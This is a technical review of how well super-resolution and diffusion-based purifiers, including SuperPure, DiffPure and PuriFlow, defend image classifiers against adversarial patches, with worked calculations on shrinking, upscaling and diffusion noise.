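# Super-resolution and diffusion purification against large adversarial patches

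## Adversarial patches, image purifiers and the claim under examination

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker places in one region of an image to make a vision model misread the whole image. Because an attacker can print the pattern as a sticker and fix it to a real object, researchers treat patches as a practical threat to systems such as surveillance cameras and driverless cars. Some defences leave the vision model unchanged and clean the image first. Researchers built these cleaning models, called purifiers, to remove faint noise spread over an entire image, whereas a patch is visible and confined to one region. Khalili, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *SuperPure* that two common types of purifier, super-resolution and diffusion models, cannot deal with patches reliably unless something else finds the patch and blanks it out.

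### Small perturbations and patches

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction can alter these numbers in two different ways.

A small perturbation changes every pixel slightly, and people generally do not notice it. A common limit is 8 out of 255, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and the standard test set.

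A patch attack leaves most of an image unchanged, but the attacker can set the pixels in the remaining area to any permitted value. Khalili and colleagues test several patch sizes, including a square of 64 × 64 pixels. On a 224 × 224 image, this patch covers 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, or 8.2% of the area, and is easy to see.

Much smaller patches are enough to fool an undefended model. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and it misclassified 99.9% of them. They traced this to two features of the network. First, ResNet-50 computes local features, each from a window of 483 × 483 pixels, so a patch almost anywhere in the picture falls inside most of the windows. Second, the network averages the local results, so a few extremely large values can outweigh all the others.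 The attack raised the share of wrong local predictions only from 59.9% to 84.4%, yet the overall prediction was wrong nearly every time. A damaged patch might therefore still cause a misclassification, provided that what remains of it produces values large enough to dominate the average.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, write the patched image as

x_adv = (1 − A)·x + A·δ

Here x is the clean image and δ is the content of the patch. A is a grid of zeros and ones, as large as the image, and the dot means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where A is 1 the first term vanishes and the pixel takes its value from δ; where A is 0 the original pixel stands. (Fu and colleagues describe A in their text as marking the region outside the patch, but the equation requires the reverse, and Xiang and colleagues, who use the same formula, set it to 1 inside.)

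Khalili and colleagues use the simpler expression x + δ, which is also the standard way to write a small perturbation. Both formulas can describe the same image, since δ can be chosen to cancel the original pixels and put the patch in their place. But the longer formula shows more clearly that an opaque patch removes the information about the original pixel values, nearly all of which survives a small perturbation. No purifier can recover that information from the patched pixels. It can leave the pattern there, alter it, or fill the region with plausible content inferred from the surroundings, which is called inpainting.

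The attacker knows A but the defender does not, so a defender who wants to blank out the patch must estimate where it lies. From here on, "mask" means this estimate, a map of the pixels to remove because they probably belong to a patch. A mask that is too small leaves part of the pattern in the image, while one that is too large or in the wrong place erases some of the object that the classifier should recognise.

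### What the two purifiers do to an image

A purifier rewrites the image before it reaches the classifier. *Fragile by Design* (2025), a study of defences in image generation, describes the aim as projecting the input back onto the "manifold of clean data", which means moving it to a nearby picture that looks like an ordinary, unattacked one. Much of the appeal is that the classifier needs no retraining.

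Super-resolution produces a larger, more detailed image from a smaller one. Simple interpolation fills in the missing pixels from their neighbours, which blurs the result, whereas a trained network adds edges and textures like those in its training photographs. In *Image super-resolution as a defense against adversarial attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues proposed using super-resolution to weaken noise that people cannot see. Because the classifier expects an image of a fixed size, a defence must both enlarge and shrink the image. Park and colleagues enlarge it first, while Fu and colleagues shrink it first. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels and discards fine grain, and the network then adds new detail to the remaining coarse shapes and colours.

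Diffusion purification relies on a model trained to remove noise from pictures. DiffPure, the standard method, adds random noise to the attacked image and then runs the diffusion model to remove it. The added noise is meant to obscure the adversarial pattern while leaving the main shapes clear enough for the model to rebuild the picture. The defender chooses the noise level, written t*, from 0, where nothing changes, to 1, where the original image is lost and the model in effect invents a new one. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same input return somewhat different pictures. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) calls each run a "draw".

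Neither process restores the original exactly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers and finds that they rarely reverse perturbations and more often smooth or redirect them. Park and colleagues also find that super-resolution alone is less effective than diffusion against small perturbations. Reconstruction error is the pixel-by-pixel difference between an image and its purified version. A large error in the patch region shows that the purifier changed the patch substantially, but the result may still fool the classifier.

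### Accuracy, and what the attacker knows

Almost every results table reports clean accuracy and robust accuracy as percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier gets right with the defence in place. Some papers, including *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), call this "standard accuracy". Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. A purifier that blurs everything may have tolerable robust accuracy and still be a poor defence, because it also lowers clean accuracy.

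Undefended clean accuracy also varies between papers. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) measures robust accuracy on 512 images that the classifier already gets right, so its undefended clean accuracy is 100%. In Fu and colleagues' main tests, it is 83.9% for the ConvNeXt classifier and 83.4% for Swin-V2. A score of 80% therefore means a loss of 20 percentage points in the first setting and less than four in the second.

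A third measure, certified accuracy, is the share of images for which a proof shows that no patch of a stated size, wherever the attacker puts it, can change the correct prediction. Robust accuracy gives no such guarantee because it only measures how a defence performed against the attacks tested.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the reported robust accuracy. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker designs the patch against the classifier alone. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch to work after purification. Results for JPEG compression, a crude purifier, vary widely. Fu and colleagues report 74.9% robust accuracy on ConvNeXt against a non-adaptive patch attack, while Kang and colleagues report 0.4% on an older classifier, Inception-V3, against an adaptive version of the same attack. The two tests differ in other ways too, so the attacker's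 knowledge cannot be assumed to explain the whole gap, but without any defence the attack reduced both classifiers' accuracy to below 5%.

Adaptive attackers usually optimise a pattern by following gradients, which measure how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some defences contain steps with no usable gradient, and they can look strong merely because the attacker's calculation fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

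Their main tool was backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The tester runs the image through the real purifier and classifier, but computes the gradient as if the purifier were a simpler function. The simplest substitute returns its input unchanged, which is reasonable when the purifier's output closely resembles its input. If the purifier is random, the tester also averages the gradient over several runs, so that the attack does not depend on a single random result. Tables mark this averaging as EOT, for "expectation over transformation". Kang and colleagues use BPDA with EOT against their own diffusion-based defence. Fu and colleagues use BPDA in their adaptive tests, and both groups allow 100 rounds of optimisation.

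*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA's simple substitute suits blurring filters and JPEG, which leave an image nearly unchanged, but that BPDA is much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images. A diffusion purifier's high robust accuracy under BPDA may therefore reflect a weak test. Low robust accuracy is firmer evidence, because a better-suited attack should do at least as well.

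Adaptive tests can also miss a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose creators had attempted adaptive tests, and concluded that each defence needs an attack tuned to it by hand. BPDA is still in use, however. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* applies it for 60 rounds and adds two checks. The first extends the attack to 180 rounds to see whether it had converged. The second confirms that accuracy does not rise when the attacker gets a larger budget, since a rise would mean the attack was failing for technical reasons.

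### The patch attacks in the tests

Four named attacks recur in the experiments on diffusion purifiers:

- AdvP is the standard form, an optimised pattern at a randomly chosen position.
- LaVAN also takes a random position but improves on the way AdvP updates the pattern.
- GDPA uses an additional generative network to optimise position and pattern together.
- RHDE works with realistic stickers and searches for the best place to put them.

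The attacks differ greatly in strength. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Inception-V3 without any defence has an accuracy of 0.0% under AdvP, 8.2% under LaVAN, 39.8% under RHDE and 64.8% under GDPA. A defended accuracy of 65% would therefore be almost no improvement under GDPA but a large recovery under AdvP. Fu and colleagues describe LaVAN as the stronger relative of AdvP. The accuracies without a defence do not support this, although the order can change once a defence is in place.

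For their main classification tests, Khalili and colleagues use a different method, masked projected gradient descent, which optimises a square patch at a random position. This makes their percentages hard to compare with those for the four attacks above, even where the classifiers are similar.

### What SuperPure claims

*SuperPure*, a May 2025 paper by Khalili and colleagues, presents a defence that uses super-resolution (SR) to find a patch and then masks it. They make the claim about purifiers in their review of related work, where they credit Mustafa and colleagues' super-resolution defence with removing subtle perturbations and DiffPure with removing mild adversarial artefacts. They write that both types of defence commonly assume low-amplitude distortions, and that large localised patches "often remain partially intact—sometimes even sharpened—after SR". They conclude that such methods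 fail to handle overt patches robustly without dedicated detection and masking.

The sentence on patches has no citation or measurement; the paragraph's references are for the earlier sentences about small perturbations. The claim is limited by "often", "partially" and "sometimes", and the remark about sharpening applies only to super-resolution. The passage makes a weaker claim about diffusion, which is that these defences assume weak distortions and do not cope robustly with patches. This is the kind of sentence that authors write to motivate a new method. It may well be right, but it combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

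A patch can survive purification in the sense that its pattern remains visible in the purified image, or in the sense that the classifier still gives the wrong answer. Either can happen without the other, since a patch may leave an obvious smear that no longer misleads the classifier, or lose much of its detail and still mislead it. Pictures of purified images show whether the pattern is visible, while robust accuracy measures whether the classifier's predictions are correct. Those predictions may also depend on whether the attacker designed the patch with the purifier in mind.

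Robust accuracy cannot be used to determine whether purification sharpens an adversarial patch, because a patch that comes through unchanged and one that comes through with crisper edges may produce the same wrong label. Testing for sharpening requires measuring contrast or fine detail inside the patch before and after purification, and stating which version of the patch is the baseline. If a defence shrinks an image and then enlarges it, the patch in the output can easily be sharper than in the shrunken copy but blurrier than the one the attacker made.

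A patch surviving purification is not enough to show that masking is necessary. If a purifier fails alone but succeeds with a mask, then masking helped that purifier in that test. Showing that masking is necessary also requires ruling out alternatives, including other purifier settings and classifiers trained to withstand patches. Even if a mask is necessary, a separate detector could supply it instead of the purifier.

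## Small perturbations: the case the purifiers were built for

Super-resolution and diffusion both became known as purifiers through their results on small perturbations. The main papers are Mustafa and colleagues' super-resolution defence (2019), the original DiffPure paper (2022), and Park and colleagues' PuriFlow (2025), which combines the two methods. All three rely on the attack being faint compared with the image.

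### Super-resolution as a noise filter

Mustafa and colleagues treat natural photographs as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Adversarial noise pushes a photograph slightly off this surface, and a network trained to produce natural-looking photographs should move it back.

Their defence has two stages, and the first removes noise with wavelets. A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a list of coefficients, each measuring how strongly the image changes at one place and one scale. In a photograph, a few large coefficients carry the important features and most of the others are close to zero. Faint noise shows up as many small coefficients, so the defence moves every coefficient c towards zero by a threshold t:

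D(c) = max(0, 1 − t/|c|) · c

With a threshold of 5, a coefficient of 3 becomes 0 and a coefficient of 100 becomes 95. The defence uses BayesShrink to set a separate threshold for each group of coefficients from an estimate of the noise. It then turns the coefficients back into an image. Within each group, coefficients are treated as noise or content based only on their size. An opaque patch with hard edges and strong colours would produce large coefficients, so this stage should leave it almost unchanged.

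In the second stage, the super-resolution network EDSR doubles the width and height of the image. Mustafa and colleagues compared the fine detail in one picture of a bird before and after this step. The network removed most of the adversarial noise but left a sparse trace of it, and it strengthened fine detail along the bird's outline. If it does the same to other strong outlines, it could sharpen the edges of a patch, although one picture with faint noise is weak evidence.

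This defence passes the enlarged image straight to the classifier, whereas some defences shrink it again first. The classifier averages its features over all positions, and Mustafa and colleagues argue that averaging over a larger image weakens the noise further.

They tested the defence with non-adaptive attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier already got right. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3, in per cent:

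| Attack | No defence | Wavelets only | Super-resolution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| FGSM, limit 2 | 31.7 | 57.3 | 92.6 | 94.2 |
| FGSM, limit 10 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 73.3 | 79.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8 | 76.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| DI²FGSM | 1.4 | 18.3 | 57.2 | 67.9 |
| MDI²FGSM | 0.6 | 5.8 | 27.1 | 31.7 |

FGSM changes all the pixels in a single step, each by at most the stated limit out of 255. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that still causes an error. DI²FGSM takes many small steps, which together change each pixel by at most 16 out of 255, and computes them on randomly resized and padded copies of the image. MDI²FGSM also carries part of each step into the next.

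Super-resolution accounts for most of the recovery, even against DI²FGSM, where the wavelet stage adds 10.7 points. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, super-resolution reaches 95.6% on its own, and the wavelet stage adds only 0.4 points. The two other classifiers in the study, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet-v2, show the same pattern.

### Is it the network or the change of size?

Mustafa and colleagues also tried plain enlargement on a second set of 1,000 images. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, nearest-neighbour interpolation, which only repeats each pixel, raised accuracy from 0.3% to 82.5%, while the super-resolution network reached 90.5% on the same set. This ablation does not show that the network works by moving images back to the manifold.

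Repeating pixels removes no noise and adds no natural detail. Most of the recovery more likely occurs because the attack fits its noise to one image size, so almost any enlargement disturbs it. Against MDI²FGSM, which is designed to withstand resizing, plain enlargement reaches only 16.1% and the network 26.1%, which fits this explanation. The network does improve on interpolation, but by much less than it improves on no defence.

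Shrinking an enlarged image back down undoes much of the benefit. Under an iterative version of FGSM, nearest-neighbour enlargement gave 86.4% accuracy, but enlarging and then shrinking gave 45.9%. This matters for later defences, many of which return the image to its original size.

Mustafa and colleagues tested the manifold idea more directly by training a second classifier on 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images to tell the two apart. It was 99.6% accurate, and it labelled about 91% of the super-resolved images as clean. But it had learned to recognise the noise of particular attacks, so a "clean" label may mean only that this noise has gone. The label would be of little use in judging an image that contains a patch.

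Enlarging the images further reduced clean accuracy, from 97.2% at double size to 79.0% at triple size and 59.2% at quadruple size. At quadruple size, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 58.9%, almost the same as without an attack, so nearly all the errors came from the purifier. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the decline to the large amount of fine detail the network adds at higher scales.

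The defence is also much weaker when the attacker knows about it. With full knowledge of both stages, iterative FGSM at a limit of 16 reduced accuracy to 30.7%, compared with 90.1% for the non-adaptive version. Mustafa and colleagues' figures therefore contradict their conclusion that the defence works equally well in both situations. They point out that an attack averaged over random transformations lowered accuracy by only 8.9% at a limit of 8, but the direct attack is the more informative test.

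### DiffPure: adding noise to remove noise

DiffPure comes from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first mixes the attacked image x_a with random noise ε:

x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α falls from 1 at noise level 0 to almost 0 at noise level 1, so the image fades as the noise grows. The second stage works back from t* to 0 in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates how to change the noisy image so that it looks more like a noisy version of a real photograph. The procedure moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier receives the final image.

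Nie and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as small local structures and offer two theorems to support the idea that noise washes these out first.

The first result concerns whole collections of images. Adding noise in the same way to the clean images and the attacked images makes the two collections steadily more alike. Nie and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. They prove that it keeps falling as noise is added until the distributions match.

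Under the same mathematical conditions, this result holds for patched images. It would also hold for photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, which a classifier is supposed to tell apart, because enough noise makes any two collections of images alike. The theorem therefore does not imply that noise removes the attack before it removes the object. Noise removes the attack first only if the attack is weaker or finer than the features that identify the object.

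The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences, and ε_a is the adversarial perturbation. γ is 0 when t* is 0 and grows with the noise level. C_δ depends on the number of pixel values and the required probability that the bound holds, and C_s comes from an assumed limit on the network's estimates.

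The first term of the bound is the full size of the perturbation, whatever the value of t*. The other two terms grow with t*. When t* is 0, the distance equals the size of the perturbation, and at any higher noise level the bound exceeds it. The inequality therefore limits the harm that purification can do, but it cannot show that purification brings the image closer to the original.

The bound is also loose. C_δ is at least the square root of twice the number of pixel values, or about 549 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, so the second term can be large even for a tiny perturbation. A large patch makes the first term several times larger, which weakens the guarantee further. This does not prove that the purified image is far from the clean one, because the bound gives only the maximum distance between them.

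Nie and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that t* must be high enough to remove the perturbation but low enough to preserve the object. They argue that a low noise level usually suffices because adversarial perturbations are usually small. Without that premise, their argument gives no reason to expect that a workable t* exists.

In Nie and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images in ten classes, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.1 for attacks that limit the change in pixel values, and 0.15 for StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. They infer that stronger perturbations need more noise.

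How much noise a defender can add without losing too much accuracy also depends on the task. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, Nie and colleagues used a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. At a noise level of 0.5, clean accuracy was 93.8%, and robust accuracy was 90.6% under BPDA with EOT at a limit of 16. On ImageNet, where classifiers must distinguish a thousand kinds of object, they used a noise level of only 0.15.

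### DiffPure's results and their later correction

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, adapted to the defence. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8, they report 70.6% robust accuracy and 89.0% clean accuracy. The best comparable classifier trained on attacked images, without extra data, had 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 and a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure had 40.9% robust accuracy, compared with 37.9% for the best such classifier.

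The advantage was greater for unfamiliar attacks. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks that limit the change to each pixel had 4.8% accuracy under StAdv, while DiffPure had 55.0%. DiffPure does not have to be trained on an attack to resist it, which is a good reason to try it on patches. But StAdv distorts the picture subtly, so this result does not extend to an opaque pattern.

Stronger testing has since lowered DiffPure's reported robustness even to small perturbations. *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, reports the newest figures, based on purifying each attacked image several times. The classifier was right on every purified version for only 17.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 12.1% of ImageNet images. When the majority of the versions decided, it was right for 39.5% and 29.7%.

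Nie and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in DiffPure. Purification is too slow for real-time use, with a running time proportional to t*. They also say that DiffPure cannot defend against "color-related corruptions", because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. They do not mention patches when discussing colour, but many patches contain areas of strong colour, and noise washes out fine local structure rather than broad changes of colour. This gives some reason to doubt that diffusion would remove such patches.

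### How diffusion protects without restoring the image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals. With an attack limit of 8, the distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, using the same measure as the bound above, and a visual similarity score fell from 0.965 to 0.796. They saw the same increase in distance when they replaced the adversarial perturbation with random noise. These measurements do not support Nie and colleagues' claim that the purified images in their samples match the clean ones.

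Diffusion must therefore protect the classifier in some other way. Liu and Wei purified slightly altered versions of one image, using the same random noise for each. The versions' typical distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. That centre was no longer the original image, but the versions had become much more alike. If the classifier correctly labels the purified clean image, it will then tend to label the purified altered versions correctly too.

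Adding more noise strengthens this effect, which Liu and Wei call compression. After 10 steps of added noise, the difference between two slightly different inputs shrank to about 55% of its original size; after 150 steps, it shrank to 20%. Robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3% when the attacker faced the same random noise as the defence. At 100 steps it was 23.7%, far below the 71.9% measured under the same type of attack when the noise varied. Liu and Wei conclude that much of the robustness reported earlier came from attackers failing to find the right direction through the noise.

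Liu and Wei define compression for tiny changes and measure it with changes no larger than the attack's limit, so their percentages cannot be applied to a patch that replaces thousands of pixels. They also find that diffusion mainly compresses changes that lead away from natural images and largely preserves changes that lead from one natural image to another. Diffusion may therefore fail to remove patches that look like ordinary stickers, since real photographs contain stickers too.

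### PuriFlow: super-resolution before diffusion

Park and colleagues built PuriFlow because diffusion can lose or distort details of the original picture. A diffusion model's network is trained on noisy versions of clean photographs, not attacked ones, so it may reconstruct an attacked image incorrectly. PuriFlow therefore doubles the image's size with super-resolution and shrinks it back to the original size before applying diffusion. It uses existing models without retraining them.

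To test each part, Park and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps and here changes each pixel by at most 4 out of 255. The attack was non-adaptive, and the noise level was very low, at 0.01.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| Super-resolution, then shrinking | 73.7 | 30.7 |
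| Diffusion | 74.5 | 38.4 |
| Both (PuriFlow) | 74.0 | 49.9 |

Super-resolution alone is weaker than diffusion, but it takes about a hundredth of the time and adds 11.5 points when the two are combined. Raising the noise level to 0.09 brought PuriFlow's robust accuracy to 68.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by only one point. When a perturbation is faint, the defender can therefore add noise without making the object unrecognizable.

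The 30.7% for super-resolution is far below what Mustafa and colleagues found. EDSR alone kept ResNet-50's accuracy at 91.0% under iterative FGSM, an attack much like PGD, even though they allowed perturbations up to four times as large. They used only images that the classifier already got right, and the networks and attack settings also differ, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. Shrinking the image back to its original size is a plausible cause, given how much it lowered accuracy in the interpolation tests.

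Park and colleagues also measured how well each purifier restores an image's features inside a classifier, VGG-19. Its early layers respond to simple patterns like edges and textures, and its later layers to larger parts of objects. For several layers, the team measured the distance between the features of the purified image and those of the clean image. Super-resolution reduced this distance in every layer measured. Diffusion did less for the early layers, even when the team raised the noise level from 0.01 to 0.09. Using both gave the best restoration across the layers.

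Developers often train super-resolution networks to reproduce VGG features, as Park and colleagues explain, so a test that measures VGG features may favour super-resolution. The improvement in robust accuracy is better evidence that the combination helps. Against patches, however, a purifier that preserves edges and textures well may also preserve those of the patch.

Adaptive attacks reduce the scores, but PuriFlow still scores higher than DiffPure. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, PuriFlow's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 52.9%, compared with 40.9% for DiffPure. Under DiffAttack, which was designed to defeat diffusion purifiers, the figures are 43.8% and 28.1%. The difference is small in some CIFAR-10 tests, such as BPDA with EOT, where the figures are 83.0% and 81.4%. Park and colleagues published before the latest corrections to DiffPure's scores, so PuriFlow's absolute figures may also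 be too high.

Like DiffPure, PuriFlow can improve predictions without restoring the original pixels. Park and colleagues applied super-resolution two or three times in a row, without diffusion. Each round moved the images further from the originals, yet robust accuracy rose before levelling off, while clean accuracy fell.

Park and colleagues offer a geometric argument for the combination, which also applies only to faint attacks. They treat the manifold of natural images as flat near the clean picture, and argue that an ideal super-resolution model, followed by shrinking, brings a degraded image close to this flat region. The approximation holds only within a tiny radius, and an image with a large opaque patch lies well outside it, so the argument does not cover such images.

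### Whether the three papers tested patches

None of the three papers includes an adversarial patch in its main experiments. Mustafa and colleagues write that super-resolution draws the classifier's attention away from "random noisy patches", meaning regions of an image covered in faint noise. Nie and colleagues used attacks with limits on pixel changes, along with StAdv. Park and colleagues included Square Attack, which could change each pixel by at most 4 out of 255 in their test, although its name suggests a patch attack.

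Khalili and colleagues are therefore right that these defences assume low-amplitude distortions. Only experiments can show whether the defences also fail against patches, and several have since tested DiffPure against them.

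## One patch followed through shrinking, upscaling and diffusion

Simple arithmetic shows roughly what each purifier does to the pixels of a patch. The invented example used here is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with an opaque patch of 64 × 64 pixels covering 8.2% of it. Except where a sentence names a source, the numbers below are original calculations that treat one colour channel at a time. They are not enough to determine whether a classifier would still err, because that depends on which parts of the pattern the classifier responds to.

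### Shrinking the image

Khalili and colleagues shrink the image by a factor of four in each direction, then enlarge it with a super-resolution network. They describe the shrinking as averaging, which replaces each 4 × 4 block of pixels with one pixel of the block's mean value. After shrinking, the photograph measures 56 × 56 pixels and the patch 16 × 16, so the patch still covers 256 of 3,136 pixels, or 8.2%.

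Averaging works well against faint random noise. Suppose a small perturbation moves every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels out of 255, independently of its neighbours. Averaging a block of 16 pixels cancels most of these changes, typically reducing the noise to a quarter of its size (1/√16), or about 2 levels. The photograph itself changes much less, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

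This calculation overstates the defence's effect in two ways. An attacker who knows about the averaging can move all 16 pixels of a block in the same direction, which leaves the full 8 levels. Some software shrinks an image by averaging only the four central pixels of each block, which would leave 4 levels instead of 2.

Now suppose the patch contains a plain square of 16 × 16 pixels, 128 levels brighter than its surroundings. After shrinking, the square measures 4 × 4 pixels and is still 128 levels brighter, because averaging identical values doesn't change them. Any square at least 7 pixels wide contains at least one complete block wherever the grid falls, so some of it always keeps its full contrast.

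Stripes 4 pixels wide keep their contrast if they line up with the blocks, but turn uniform grey if they are offset by 2 pixels. Alternating stripes 1 or 2 pixels wide always turn grey.

Many patches contain a lot of this fine grain. Khalili and colleagues start their patch attack from random values across the full brightness range and adjust them over 100 rounds, so their patches probably keep some pixel-by-pixel texture. If the values in a patch were completely random between 0 and 255, they would typically differ from their mean by 74 levels. Averaging during shrinking would reduce this to 18 levels, which is still more than twice as strong as a perturbation of 8 levels. However, the remaining texture is no longer the pattern that the attacker optimised, so it may have lost much of its effect.

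An attacker can avoid this damage by making the patch smooth. Khalili and colleagues tested a defence that shrinks the image and enlarges it again without a super-resolution network, against an attacker who knew about the defence. Their ResNet-152 classifier had an accuracy of 9.1% with a patch of 48 × 48 pixels and 4.9% with one of 64 × 64. With no defence and a non-adaptive attack, its accuracy was 14.3% and 4.4%. Plain resizing therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who had allowed for it.

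### What the energy formula measures

Khalili and colleagues give a mathematical reason for expecting shrinking to weaken patches. They write D_s for shrinking by a factor s and δ for the change that the patch makes to the image, and approximate the result as

‖D_s(δ)‖² ≈ (1/s²) · ‖δ‖²

The energy of the patch, ‖δ‖², is the sum of its squared pixel values. With s = 4, the energy falls to one sixteenth of its original value. Khalili and colleagues interpret this as a substantial decrease in the size of the perturbation, caused by averaging.

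A smooth patch shows why that conclusion does not follow. If the patch makes every pixel 100 levels brighter, its energy is 4,096 × 100², or 40,960,000. After shrinking, its energy is 256 × 100², or 2,560,000, exactly one sixteenth as much. The energy fell only because there are fewer pixels to add up, and every remaining pixel is still 100 levels too bright.

The smooth parts of the clean photograph lose the same share of their energy for the same reason, so the patch is no weaker relative to its surroundings. When the purifier enlarges the image again, it replaces the missing pixels, and if these have the same coarse colours as before, the patch regains all its energy.

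If the patch is instead random noise that changes each pixel independently by about 100 levels, up or down, averaging reduces the typical change to 25 levels. The total energy is then 256 × 25², or 160,000, which is 1/256 of the original. In general, the energy falls to 1/s⁴ of the original because there are s² times fewer pixels and the squared change in each is s² times smaller.

The factor 1/s² is the smallest reduction that block averaging can produce, because the square of a mean is never greater than the mean of the squares. A patch reaches this limit only if its change is constant within each block, so that averaging does not weaken it. The formula therefore describes the attacker's best case. The claim that shrinking favours the defender requires patches to lose a larger share of their energy than photographs do, which is plausible for finely textured patches but false for smooth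 ones.

### Enlarging the image with a network

The super-resolution network in SuperPure is Real-ESRGAN, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Real-ESRGAN*, designed to restore low-quality photographs. They made their training pairs by damaging good pictures on purpose:

x = [(y ⊛ k)↓r + n]_JPEG

The training procedure blurs a high-quality picture y with a filter k, resizes it by a factor r, adds noise n and compresses the result as a JPEG file. It then repeats the sequence with different settings, because pictures on the internet have often been edited and compressed several times. The network receives the damaged picture x and learns to return y, which usually means turning soft edges into crisp ones.

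Suppose the background has brightness 60, the patch has brightness 190, and the border between them runs through the middle of a block. After shrinking, the pixels across the border have brightness 60, 125 and 190. Linear interpolation would turn them into a gradual slope about eight pixels wide. A network trained on the pairs above would more likely produce a jump one or two pixels wide.

That edge is sharper than the interpolated one, but no sharper than the border the attacker made, where brightness jumped from 60 to 190 between two neighbouring pixels. A purifier that shrinks first therefore tends to restore sharpness that it has just removed. A patch could come out sharper than it went in under other conditions:

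- The patch may already be blurred in the input. A camera softens the edges of a printed sticker, and Wang and colleagues trained their network to reverse camera blur, among other defects.
- The purifier may enlarge the image before shrinking it. The network then works on the complete patch, and the later averaging removes only part of what it adds. Khalili and colleagues use this order in a final optional step, after which they see clearer boundaries in clean photographs.
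- The network may exaggerate the edge. If it turned brightness values of 60 and 190 into 50 and 200 next to the border, the contrast there would rise from 130 to 150 levels.

Photographers call the last effect overshoot. Wang and colleagues added it to many of the damaged training pictures so that Real-ESRGAN would learn to remove it. But Real-ESRGAN is also a generative adversarial network (GAN): a second network learns to tell its output from real photographs, and Real-ESRGAN learns to produce output that the second network mistakes for real. Wang and colleagues note that GAN training can produce over-sharp artefacts, and that spectral normalisation, a technique for stabilising the second network, reduces them. These opposing effects make it hard to predict from training alone how Real-ESRGAN will treat the edges of an adversarial patch.

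Sharper edges do not necessarily make the attack stronger. The upscaling network estimates the detail that shrinking removed, based on ordinary photographs. It is unlikely to recreate a precise fine texture, but it may restore large coloured shapes with clean outlines and plausible surfaces, which might help a patch that relies on those shapes.

### How much noise hides a patch

DiffPure multiplies the attacked image by √α and adds random noise multiplied by √(1 − α). Brightness here runs from −1 to 1, and the noise has a typical size of 1 per pixel before this scaling. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), the paper that introduced this form of diffusion, derives α from a noise rate β, which sets how quickly the image fades. Nie and colleagues let β rise in a straight line but do not state its end values. The calculation here uses the usual ones,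 0.1 and 20, which *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) gives for the original method. Adding up β from 0 to t* gives

α = exp(−0.1·t* − 9.95·t*²)

At a noise level of 0.15, which Nie and colleagues use on ImageNet, α is 0.79. The procedure multiplies the image by 0.89 and adds noise with a typical size of 0.46. After correcting for this scaling, the effect is equivalent to adding noise of about 66 brightness levels to the original image, which hides a change of 8 levels in one pixel.

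A larger feature is easier to make out, because averaging over its area reduces the noise. Over a square of 16 × 16 pixels, the noise in the mean is only 66/16, or about 4 levels. If the square differs from its surroundings by half the brightness range, or about 128 levels, it is 31 times stronger than the remaining noise. In general, for a uniform square of side L and contrast a,

signal-to-noise ratio = √α · a · L / √(1 − α)

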